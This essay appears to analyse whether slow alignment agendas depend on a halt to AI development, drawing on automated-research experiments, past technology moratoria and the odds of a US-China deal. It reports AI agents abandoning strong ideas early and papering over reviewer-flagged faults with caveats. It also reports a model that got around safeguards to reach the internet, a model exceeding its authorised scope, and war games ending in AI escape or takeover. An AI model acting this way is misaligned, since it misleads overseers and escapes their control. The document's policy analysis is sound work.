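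The agents did all the engineering, ran hundreds of experiments, fixed broken computers and proposed hypotheses much like the authors' own. But they abandoned the good hypotheses after small, weak tests. One had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers kept identifying the main faults in the drafts, and the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

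The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so a fault in one company's model is a less likely explanation. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, and better models may soon do well at this. Even so, the contrast suggests that Anthropic's result depended heavily on the score. The agents used it to decide which ideas to drop, and agents without it dropped the wrong ones.

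### Whether this carries over to theory

Parts of agent theory are easy to check, but there is no score for how well it applies to real AI systems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Proving a theorem is a crisp task, but deciding whether the theorem describes any AI that someone will actually build is a fuzzy one, and people may judge it badly.

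So a hand-off to AI could work well for the proofs but badly for choosing what to prove. This partly supports Nesov's argument, because humans could supply the definitions and questions and leave the rest to AI. But in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, humans did supply the question, and the agents still gave up on their most ambitious ideas within ten hours. One agent concluded from a few failed attempts that no approach of that type could work. An agent that reasoned this way about an unfinished theory might report that the theory was a dead end.

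Mistakes of this sort could also be hard to notice. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that training AI systems to win human approval leaves mainly the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Later experiments expose such errors in most sciences, but an error in alignment research might be discovered only after a company had released a dangerous system. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Ord, in an interview with Robert Wiblin, says that much depends on whether progress requires improving a measurable result step by step, which current models may be able to do, or having rare creative ideas, which they haven't yet shown they can do.

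Having many AI researchers would not remove the serial constraint either. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that a million researchers help only if they can divide the work, avoid repeating each other and combine their results. Copies of one model tend to share biases. But AI researchers don't need years of training, and they may be much easier to coordinate than people. Theory could benefit more than experimental work because its successive steps are mostly thinking, which faster chips could speed up.

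### Adding the hand-off to the formula

In the expected-value formula, the hand-off increases r(s), the risk reduction, in the scenario without a slowdown. Call the increase h:

h = q × g

Here q is the probability that, without a slowdown, capable and trustworthy AI systems take up the agenda and finish it in time for developers to use the result. The other factor, g, is how many percentage points today's human work adds, in that case, to what those systems would have achieved without it.

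An agenda stops being pause-contingent when at least half of its expected value comes from the scenario without a slowdown. If the future is equally valuable in both scenarios, this happens when the agenda's benefit without a slowdown, divided by its benefit with one, is at least the odds of a slowdown, p/(1 − p). The thresholds below are for agenda A, which cuts risk by 4 points with a slowdown and, before any hand-off, by 0.1 points without one.

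| Probability of a slowdown | Benefit needed without one, as a share of the benefit with one | Size of h needed for agenda A (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.11 |
| 10% | 11% | 0.34 |
| 20% | 25% | 0.90 |
| 30% | 43% | 1.61 |

The more likely a slowdown is, the larger the hand-off has to be for A to stop being pause-contingent. If usefulness falls tenfold without a slowdown, as Charbel-Raphaël guesses, A's benefit in that case would be 0.4 points, which corresponds to an h of 0.3. A would then remain pause-contingent only if the probability of a slowdown were above about 9 per cent.

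Agenda A is a better choice than safety engineering, agenda B, at any probability of a slowdown once h exceeds 0.4. When h is 0.3, A is better if the probability of a slowdown is above only about 3 per cent, compared with 12 per cent when there is no hand-off. A critic who discounts slow research by a factor of ten may therefore still have reason to support A, provided that its assumed 4 points are roughly right.

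The tenfold discount probably still favours A too much, however, because h counts only what today's work adds. If AI systems would get three-quarters of the benefit without current theorists' help, h falls from 0.3 to 0.075 and the break-even probability rises again to about 10 per cent. The runs in which human ideas made no difference are weak evidence that g is low, and the rejected papers are weak evidence that q is low. Safety engineering might also raise q by making the AI systems more trustworthy, in which case part of the value of any successful hand-off should be credited to B.

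For two of the slow agendas, h is close to zero however capable the AI systems become. AI could design better verification devices, but without an agreement there would be nothing for them to verify. It could speed up the genetics research behind embryo selection, but the children would still take just as long to grow up.

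## Past technology moratoria as evidence about an AI halt

States have never agreed to a coordinated halt on AI, so nobody can measure the probability of one directly. But scientists and governments have paused other research and technology for months or years, and these moratoria can serve as a reference class for estimating how likely an AI halt is. They are also evidence about leverage, because they show how much safety research people managed to do while the risky work was paused.

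| Moratorium | In force | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 to February 1975 | 7 months |
| Nuclear tests | November 1958 to September 1961 | 2 years 10 months |
| US funding of gain-of-function research | October 2014 to December 2017 | 3 years 2 months |
| New genetically modified crops in Europe | 1999 to 2004 | About 5 years |
| Heritable genome editing | Calls since 2015 | No agreed start or end |

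None of the completed moratoria lasted the ten years or more that the mathematical theory of agents would probably need. Most lasted long enough to develop verification technology, which would take an estimated two or three years.

### The recombinant DNA pause

In 1971, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, phoned to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work. By 1973, a simpler technique let many more laboratories join DNA from different species. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), scientists began calling Berg for the materials to do what he called "some kind of horror experiment", and he found that they had not considered the danger.

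In July 1974, a committee led by Berg asked scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would have combined DNA from animal viruses with DNA from other viruses or from plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to each other. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, found that everyone complied, although nobody enforced the request. The committee had kept the list short partly so that others would accept it.

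The pause ended in February 1975, when about 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports overwhelming support for the statement "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Issues' *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* says instead that the meeting recommended extending the moratorium. Both accounts are partly right, since most experiments resumed under safety rules while a few of the most dangerous stayed off limits.

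The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, made the rules a condition of its grants and did not ease them substantially until the end of 1978. A seven-month pause therefore led to almost four years of regulation that slowed the research. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own three-month ban in 1976. Members of Congress had introduced 16 bills by 1978, but none led to federal regulation.

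### What biologists did with the time

The biologists mostly produced documents in those seven months. Three working groups prepared reports on the hazards for Asilomar. One wrote a detailed classification of experiments that later became a template for the NIH rules. Another misunderstood the schedule and drafted its report the night before the conference opened. Roy Curtiss, a geneticist at the University of Alabama, stopped some of his own experiments and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum on when *E. coli* might be dangerous.

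The most useful technical idea was biological containment, altering an organism so that it cannot survive outside the laboratory. The biologist Sydney Brenner led a session on it at Asilomar, and one group drafted a design for a safer virus overnight. According to Time's *Making a Safer Microbe*, Curtiss proposed a severely weakened strain of *E. coli* and volunteered to make it.

The strain he made, χ1776, could not grow without two kinds of nutrient that researchers had to supply. According to *Safety by design*, it was also so sensitive to bile that it could not colonise a mammal's gut, even without competing microbes. *Auxotrophy to Xeno-DNA* describes it as the first *E. coli* strain built in this way for safety. Grace notes that it was hardier than its makers believed, and that laboratories eventually dropped it for strains that were easier to work with. But researchers still use the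 general method.

This work did not need the pause. The patent on the strain, *Modified Microorganisms and Method of Preparing and Using Same*, stems from an application filed in September 1976, 19 months after the pause had ended. The work depended much more on federal grants and the new safety rules. Time's *Doomsday* reported that the scientists at Asilomar wanted containment to include bacteria too disabled to live outside a test tube, so people impatient to do their experiments had a strong reason to want such a strain. The pause may have helped indirectly, because it led to the conference and freed some of Curtiss's time.

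A pause could not settle how dangerous the research was, either. Fredrickson observes that the working groups wanted to restrict the same experiments that would eventually provide the answers. In 1977, another conference dismissed the fear that the standard laboratory strain could easily become a dangerous gut pathogen. According to the National Library of Medicine, Curtiss himself came to regard experiments with that strain as harmless and called for looser rules. Berg (1995) wrote that after millions of experiments, the overwhelming judgement was that the people who had seen no risk were right.

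An AI halt that left researchers without new models to test could face the same difficulty, and support for it might weaken for lack of evidence either way.

### Nuclear tests and the science of detecting them

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958, amid public alarm about radioactive fallout, while they negotiated a permanent ban. All three largely kept to the moratorium for almost three years without an agreed inspection system, but France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union ended the moratorium by resuming tests on 1 September 1961. Over the next two months it exploded dozens of weapons, including the most powerful one ever tested, so its laboratories had clearly kept designing weapons during the moratorium. This closely parallels the worry about compute overhang, which is that computing power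 would keep growing during an AI halt and allow a sudden jump in capabilities when the halt ended.

The negotiators' main technical problem was that an underground explosion can look like an earthquake. Seismologists had little evidence for telling the two apart. Only one underground nuclear test had taken place before experts met in Geneva in summer 1958, and only a few dozen institutions in the world practised seismology, mostly with paper records. In early 1959, the Panel on Seismic Improvement, a group of American scientists, urged their government to build trial detection networks without delay. The panel also wanted new instruments for the world's existing seismic stations within a year, even if the United States had to supply them alone.

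On 2 September 1959, the US Defense Department started a research programme, later called Vela, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). In May 1960, the president announced a major expansion of its seismic part to support the treaty talks (Bates, *Vela Uniform*, 1961). The funding gave seismology modern instruments, a worldwide network of standard stations and far more researchers.

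The moratorium probably helped this research mainly by making it urgent, since diplomats were waiting for an answer. The concern behind the research was older. President Eisenhower had proposed technical talks on detection in the spring of 1958, and Bacher, in *The Need for Detection*, dates their planned start to 1 July, four months before testing stopped. The United States would also have wanted to know about Soviet tests whether or not it was testing weapons itself, and Vela continued after the moratorium collapsed. The halt made part of the work harder, because seismologists had no new nuclear explosions to record.

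The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 is the best historical parallel for verification technology, and it complicates the claim that verification devices must exist before states will stop. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing without such devices, but the halt was informal and the Soviet Union ended it unilaterally. The treaty they signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where tests were hardest to verify. Better seismology in 1958 might have made a wider ban possible, so the episode still supports starting verification research early.

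### Virus research, crops and embryos

Gain-of-function research alters a virus to learn what would make it spread more easily or cause worse disease. In October 2014, after several accidents with dangerous pathogens at American government laboratories, the US government stopped funding such experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* contrasts this government-imposed pause with the one biologists adopted voluntarily in 1974. The 2014 pause did not bind researchers with other funding, and officials soon exempted some projects. It ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a system for reviewing proposals individually. That system and a commissioned study of the risks and benefits were the main products of the three-year pause.

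The longest of the five moratoria was in Europe and was never formally declared. From about 1999, several European Union governments responded to public opposition by blocking approvals of new genetically modified crops. Laboratory research continued, and farmers in North and South America kept planting modified crops. Officials again used the time mainly to write rules, and approvals resumed in 2004 after the EU had passed stricter requirements for labelling and tracing modified food.

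Heritable genome editing makes changes to an embryo, egg or sperm that later generations inherit. In 2015, prominent scientists called for a moratorium on using it to make babies while they and others discussed the risks. They did not ask laboratories to stop basic research, and editing methods improved quickly. In 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in China, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. Another group called for a global moratorium in 2019. Many countries ban the practice in their own laws, but they never agreed to a global moratorium.

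In the five cases, nobody stopped in order to finish research that needed many years. The weakened bacterium and the seismic instruments were engineering projects with clear goals. Governments paid for the bacterium because they wanted safe experiments, and for the instruments because they wanted a treaty. These projects are some evidence about how verification technology would fare in a halt, but hardly any about agent theory, which has no comparable customer.

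### Is restraint more common than it looks?

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, thinks people underestimate how often states and companies hold back from a technology. His examples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and a Soviet version of the internet. States considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Maas argues that such cases leave little trace. People remember the weapons that governments built, and tend to assume that the abandoned projects they hear of would never have worked.

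Katja Grace's study of Asilomar covers only one case, but she too found restraint that a sceptic would not have expected. Scientists raised the alarm, organised the pause and kept to it without being legally required to. Grace thinks their compliance with a short, narrow pause is weak evidence that they would have accepted a complete halt, because stopping the whole field indefinitely would have been a far larger sacrifice.

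Others doubt that these precedents apply to AI. Thorsteinson, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the biologists of 1974 expected to resume work within months, while an AI pause would ideally last much longer and might have no end date. The historians in *Issues* conclude that voluntary moratoria have "rarely, if ever, proven sufficient", and that public debate and law were the main means of governing recombinant DNA.

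Maas accepts much of this. He says technologies have been easier to give up when they promised no profit until the end of a long development, when a single institution controlled them, or when the public disliked them. He already thought AI fitted these conditions poorly in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT showed how profitable an unfinished AI could be.

### Secrecy, field size and money

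Grace's finding of universal compliance covers only research that other scientists could see. Thorsteinson points out that the pause did not stop the Soviet Union's DNA research, which continued in a secret biological weapons programme. The Soviet scientists' spokesman at Asilomar told the meeting that scientists could stay united in a politically divided world, but the Soviet scientists there may not have known about the programme.

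Large AI training runs should be harder to conceal than laboratory biology. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, finds that controls work much better on physical assets than on knowledge, and suggests that an international system like the one for nuclear technology could work for AI that needs costly, traceable equipment. Controls on equipment would help enforce a limit on training runs but would not help much with algorithmic research, which a state could continue in secret, as the Soviet Union did with genetics.

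The size of the AI field is a weaker objection to a halt than it first seems. Molecular biology was small enough in 1975 for one committee to invite most of the people who mattered, and the astronomer Martin Rees suspects that this made agreement easier. AI research is enormous and spread around the world, but a coordinated halt would need a few governments to control the few companies and data centres that can train frontier models, rather than the consent of every AI researcher.

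Commercial stakes are a more serious obstacle. Berg believed that Congress lost interest in banning recombinant DNA research once people saw that it could make money. Companies followed the safety rules more carefully than most universities, though no law required them to. But those rules let them continue their work, which a halt would not. The European crop moratorium shows that governments can hold back a profitable product for years when voters dislike it. Yet the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged it at the World Trade Organization, even though the companies could still sell their seeds elsewhere. A worldwide AI halt would leave companies with nowhere else to operate, so they would have more reason to fight it.

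### What base rate the cases support

The five moratoria cannot by themselves provide a base rate, meaning the share of similar past cases in which something happened. People remember these five because something stopped or because the attempt became notorious. A fair count would include failed calls for a halt, most of which are obscure.

In 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission. They refused at first, but some journals later agreed to hold papers back. Soviet physicists noticed that papers had stopped appearing, took this as confirmation that fission weapons were possible, and pressed the Soviet government to act. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models, but developers ignored it.

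People forget failed moratoria, which makes moratoria look more successful than they are. They also overlook abandoned projects like those Maas describes, which makes restraint look rarer than it is. These biases don't cancel out, because the first concerns public calls to stop and the second concerns quiet decisions not to build. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint, but he says many need more analysis. Even a perfect list wouldn't show how often restraint occurs without a comparable list of technologies that people went ahead and built.

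The table shows how much the answer depends on the choice of cases. It first uses four calls by scientists or campaigners (nuclear fission in 1939, recombinant DNA in 1974, genome editing in 2015 and AI in 2023), then the five moratoria from the start of this section. The last column gives the 95 per cent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of underlying rates consistent with so few cases.

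| Cases | What counts as success | Result | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four calls to stop | Full compliance by open researchers | 1 of 4 (25%) | 1–81% |
| The same four calls | At least partial compliance | 3 of 4 (75%) | 19–99% |
| Five moratoria | At least ten years without a known breach | 0 of 5 (0%) | 0–52% |
| The same five, plus human reproductive cloning | At least ten years without a known breach | 1 of 6 (17%) | 0–64% |

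Including human cloning changes the result because nobody has credibly produced a cloned human in the decades since scientists almost universally rejected the idea. Stanford Law School counts it as only a partial parallel, since there was no formal call for a moratorium, and leaving it out would be just as reasonable. The intervals also understate the uncertainty, because they are calculated as if the cases were a random sample of one kind of event, which they plainly are not.

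Counting the individual states that showed restraint leads to a different error, because a coordinated halt fails if even one capable state refuses. Vermeer notes that dozens of states could have built nuclear weapons and only ten ever did, but a halt that required all of them to abstain would still have failed. If five states each had a 70 per cent chance of holding back and decided independently, the chance that all five would is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. A treaty would tie their decisions together and could raise that chance considerably, but how much depends on politics that the older cases don't show.

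These cases are consistent with a probability of anywhere from almost zero to about a half for a ten-year halt among rival powers. The low end deserves more weight, because none of the cases combined rival powers, large profits and a ten-year stop. No calculation can narrow this range to a single figure, and any single estimate depends more on which cases are judged to resemble AI than on the history itself. In the earlier worked example, agent theory became the better choice once a long enough slowdown was more than about 12 per cent likely. That threshold is well inside the range, so a researcher cannot choose between the two agendas from the historical record alone.

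## How likely an international halt to frontier AI is

The historical record leaves the chance of a ten-year coordinated halt anywhere from almost zero to about a half. A closer estimate has to start with the two governments that would make the deal. Washington would have to want a halt, and Beijing would have to agree to one. Each would need a way to check that the other was complying, and the deal would then have to last. The chance of all this is

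P(halt) = P(W) × P(A | W) × P(V | W, A) × P(L | W, A, V)

W means that the US government wants a halt, A that the Chinese government agrees, V that the two can verify compliance, and L that the deal lasts. The vertical bar means "given that", so P(A | W) is the chance that the Chinese government agrees if the US government wants a halt.

### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the scenario that Kokotajlo's team published in July 2026, is the most detailed account of how these conditions could be met. The AI Futures Project presented it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it assumes the US government does what his team advises. Other governments in the scenario act as the team expects they would, and cheat when they would benefit from it.

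In this scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal, but the United States and China reach one in 2029. They agree to limit automated AI research and to raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities in step with each other. Developers publish their model designs, training methods and alignment techniques, but keep customers' conversations and the models themselves private. Companies in several countries reach similar capabilities, so that nobody gains a commanding lead.

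The last principle is that progress must be reversible, because a compute overhang would otherwise build up. Each side could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres. The United States might also build data centres in Mongolia, and China in Canada, so that each side's troops could destroy the other's machines without attacking its territory. The plan has no global regulator, and each country polices its own companies in full view of the others.

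Plan A mostly caps AI development, but it stops all development twice. The first stop lasts about six months in 2029, while the two states set up their monitoring. The second comes in the 2030s, when AI approaches the limit of what people can control, and can continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment.

According to 80,000 Hours, the team put the probability of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. He said a major deal with China, a real slowdown by the companies and fully open research all seem unlikely, with open research probably the least likely. The range is a judgement by people who want the plan to succeed, and it has no deadline and no rule for what counts as "something like it".

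Kokotajlo has since revised two of the beliefs behind the scenario. He now wishes it had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to do the same. After hearing from a variety of people, he considers this more plausible and a better strategy. China would take an American proposal more seriously if American companies were already regulated, and the regulations would provide some protection if a breakthrough came during the talks.

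Kokotajlo's timeline, which in the summer gave even odds of automated AI research by the end of 2028, has also shortened. By late November he expected superintelligence in 2027, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). His opponent in that debate, the researcher Ege Erdil, put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20 per cent, while Kokotajlo put it at more than 50 per cent. Neither of Kokotajlo's revisions comes with a new probability for the deal, but the shorter timeline should lower it, since an agreement that starts in 2029 is too late for superintelligence in 2027. Shorter timelines might also alarm governments sooner, which would make a deal more likely.

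### Preparing to halt before deciding to

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes four ways that states might respond to advanced AI. Governments could continue with light regulation, the United States could run a national project to build advanced AI first, or rival states could deter each other by threatening sabotage. Barnett and Scher consider these three unacceptably dangerous. Their report centres on the fourth, in which governments build the means to stop AI development, without necessarily having decided to use them.

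*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* favors a route called "Off Switch and Halt". States would first build the technical, legal and institutional capacity to restrict dangerous AI development worldwide, and would later use it for a coordinated halt. The capacity would also help against misuse and war, so officials who doubt that AI could escape human control might still fund it.

In July 2026, employees of AI companies similarly asked for tools to pace development in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Someone can sign such a letter without wanting a halt today, so it is better evidence of support for the tools than for a halt. Kokotajlo had also noticed that some company researchers seemed interested in a rule limiting how much computing power their employers use for research.

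### Would Washington want a halt?

An international halt to frontier AI does not look likely at present. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that at a November summit in Shenzhen, President Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. He called the technology almost completely good, with some bad elements that need watching. Before an earlier summit in September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had asked both countries to slow down, but *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reported that neither leader seemed interested.

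Kokotajlo puts less weight on such statements because governments have reversed themselves on AI before. The same administration treated licensing AI models as a terrible idea, then stepped in to stop a deployment of Anthropic's Claude over fears that users could get around its safeguards. He thinks people in Washington are good at judging what is feasible now but bad at predicting what will be feasible in a few years.

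His team has also run about 100 war games, in which players take the roles of governments, companies and AI systems. In a minority of the games, the United States and China agreed to shut AI down, but usually after a superintelligent AI had escaped control. The games are weak evidence, since players are only guessing at what leaders would do, but they suggest that a halt could come too late to give safety researchers any extra time.

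The plan also has to appeal to leaders who care mainly about power. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compared it to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo replies that self-interest is enough, because nearly everyone has reason to fear a race that could let one company head or politician take over the country, or provoke a rival into war. He concedes that a president or chief executive who expects to win the race is the hardest to persuade.

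Investors would be hard to persuade too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* predicts that a US slowdown would hurt American AI companies and the stock market, even though the lost revenue would not necessarily go to Chinese competitors. Plan A limits the damage by letting existing data centres keep serving customers. A complete shutdown would cost far more, giving the companies more reason to lobby against it.

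Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the security consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed arms control negotiators and concluded that a US–China AI treaty would not happen on the current path. In an interview with Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie called a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. The brothers expect the US and Chinese presidents to make an emergency deal after an AI incident that kills people. Such a deal could start within days, but a later president could drop it as quickly.

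### Would Beijing agree?

Kokotajlo suspects that Chinese leaders don't take loss of control very seriously and believe that time is on their side. As long as they believe both, they have little reason to sign a deal. He expects that they will eventually see that America's advantage in computing power keeps them from catching up, and that they will then want one. He guessed that the United States was less likely than China to end up wanting a deal, because the country in the lead tends to think things are going fine.

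ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. An American slowdown would therefore slow China as well. This weakens the argument that the United States cannot risk slowing down first, and it means that the United States could slow development through its own regulation, without a coordinated international halt.

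The terms of a deal may be harder to settle than the principle. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to use a threat to get a mutual deal. Under Plan A, the United States keeps its lead in computing power throughout, but Chinese companies catch up in what their models can do. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* counts this enforced tie as a reason for China to sign, but the tie would also make the plan hard to win support for in Washington.

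China is publicly more open to cooperation than the United States. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked in Shenzhen for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. However, the Chinese state owns the newspaper, and Beijing can make such statements without committing to stop anything.

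### Could each side check the other?

Only a few companies can design or manufacture advanced AI chips, so two governments acting together could control where new ones go. Finding the existing chips is harder, but Kokotajlo's team thinks it could trace 98.5 per cent of them through sales records and the size of the buildings that house them. Auditors would then watch the declared sites. Scott Alexander estimates on Astral Codex Ten that the monitoring technology is one to two years away, but he isn't a neutral judge, because he helped write parts of Plan A and has recommended grants to groups building that technology.

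Jeremie Harris says that nobody today has the technology to be confident that China has stopped. Kokotajlo says that a deal could begin without it, because inspectors could visit the data centres and touch the chips to confirm they were cold. The two claims are compatible because inspectors can already check a complete shutdown, but verifying a cap that lets data centres serve customers while forbidding large training runs needs devices that don't yet exist at scale. Kokotajlo thinks a crash programme could set up that verification system in six to 18 months, with the existing machines switched off in the meantime.

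If Chinese companies have bought smuggled chips, Beijing may not know where all of them are, in which case it could not prove its good faith even if it wanted to. Kokotajlo therefore thinks the United States should either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them.

Better algorithms are a deeper problem, because they reduce the number of chips a hidden project would need and so would make verification less reliable the longer a halt went on. The team calculates that a hidden project with 1.5 per cent of the chips would take more than a decade to become dangerous. One commenter on the launch post thought researchers would probably find and publish a much more efficient method before then, and wanted legal limits on sharing such discoveries. Kokotajlo answered that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic research, and that restricting what researchers may tell each other would make it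 harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter pointed out that if both governments learned of such a method, each could use it in secret.

### Would the deal last?

Arms control includes both lasting and short-lived agreements. The START treaties between Washington and Moscow limited nuclear weapons for decades, until tensions over Ukraine led to a suspension in 2023 and the last treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years, by Alexander's count.

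Kokotajlo thinks Plan A would most likely fail because a regulator approves a dangerous AI by mistake while the deal still holds. The second most likely failure, in his view, is that the deal collapses, possibly because of a war over Taiwan. About ten of his team's war games started from an informal agreement between the two powers, and these went better on average. But in roughly two of them, the players cut computing power sharply and skipped the open research. This left few people able to work with advanced AI, and they made little progress on alignment over several years. A new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over.

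### What the US–China dialogue has produced

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported. In September they agreed to hold the next round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, Beijing said it respected the American wording but did not say whether it agreed.

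US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced in November that the dialogue had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report on his speech by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says that the two governments were setting up the incident channel and expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. After the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Bessent said that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that this agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. The agreement goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to fire nuclear weapons.

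None of the results announced by the end of November limits training runs, data centres or AI research. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that even the incident channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in the same article that September's modest results may be close to the most that the relationship allows.

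Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* adds that the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. The leaders plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. So far, the dialogue is modest evidence that Beijing would negotiate and almost no evidence that Washington would ask for a halt.

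### Why the conditions are not independent

A warning shot could make both governments more willing at once, and would give them a reason to pay for inspections and keep the deal going. The numbers below are illustrative and assume a 20 per cent chance of a severe warning shot in time to act. Each row gives the chance that its condition and all those above it are met.

| Condition | With a warning shot | Without one | Overall |
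|---|---|---|---|
| Washington wants a halt | 60% | 5% | 16% |
| Beijing agrees | 42% | 1.5% | 9.6% |
| They can verify compliance | 34% | 0.9% | 7.4% |
| The deal lasts ten years | 13% | 0.2% | 2.8% |

About 95 per cent of the final probability comes from the scenario with a warning shot. A forecaster who treated the conditions as independent would multiply their average probabilities of 16, 38, 64 and 24 per cent and get 0.9 per cent, about a third of the right answer.

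Other factors make a deal less likely. A large American lead makes Beijing more willing to sign and Washington less willing, while a small lead does the reverse, so the two governments may want a halt in different years. Verification can also affect the first two conditions, since leaders who know they can detect cheating have less to fear from an agreement. This is the best argument for building verification devices while neither government wants a halt.

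### How much depends on the definition

People who give very different probabilities for a halt may have different events in mind.

| What counts as a halt | Has it happened? | Would Plan A count? |
|---|---|---|
| The two governments agree to talk about AI dangers | Yes, in 2026 | Yes |
| They agree on a verified cap, however long it lasts | No | Yes |
| They stop all frontier training for at least a year | No | Not in 2029, but perhaps in the 2030s |
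| A verified cap lasts ten years | No | Yes, if the deal holds |
| They shut down frontier AI for 25 years or more | No | Only if the second stop lasted that long |

The team's estimate of 5 to 20 per cent fits the second definition best. If a third of such deals lasted ten years, the probability under the fourth definition would be about 2 to 7 per cent. A forecasting question about a one-year stop to all training could resolve "no" in 2030 even if Plan A were fully in force, because the plan's first stop lasts only six months. Any forecasting question therefore needs to state who must stop what, and for how long.

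The choice of definition affects how research is valued. The probability of a ten-year halt, 2 to 7 per cent, is below the 12 per cent threshold for agent theory in the worked example, so the other kinds of slowdown would have to make up the difference. Verification technology pays off even if a halt meets only the second definition, because it is useful to any government that wants a cap, including one that later abandons the cap.

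Enhancing human intelligence genetically would need a halt close to the last definition. Kokotajlo's team includes a full shutdown, called Plan S, among its alternatives, and he says he might switch to it if states could make deals that stayed stable for decades. He currently expects it to be less feasible than Plan A and more likely to collapse. One commenter on the launch post preferred to restrict the chip supply heavily while algorithmic research continued more slowly, and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Restricting chips would also leave a smaller compute overhang if the deal failed, because the extra chips would never have been made.

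## Regulatory brakes and company pauses

Companies and individual governments can slow AI development without a US-China deal. Some did so in 2026, though only for weeks or months at a time. A regulatory brake usually also applies to competitors in the same country, whereas a company pause applies only to the developer that chose it.

Some companies have written down when they would have to pause. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field such as cybersecurity needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. The requirement during development could hold up training, but this would be a company pause rather than a regulatory one, because OpenAI can rewrite the framework.

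### The pauses of 2026

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The pause lasted two weeks and covered work to prepare the company's latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI later said that it had also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

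A broader pause followed in September. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI had stopped training its most powerful models after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, so the pause had no fixed length. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

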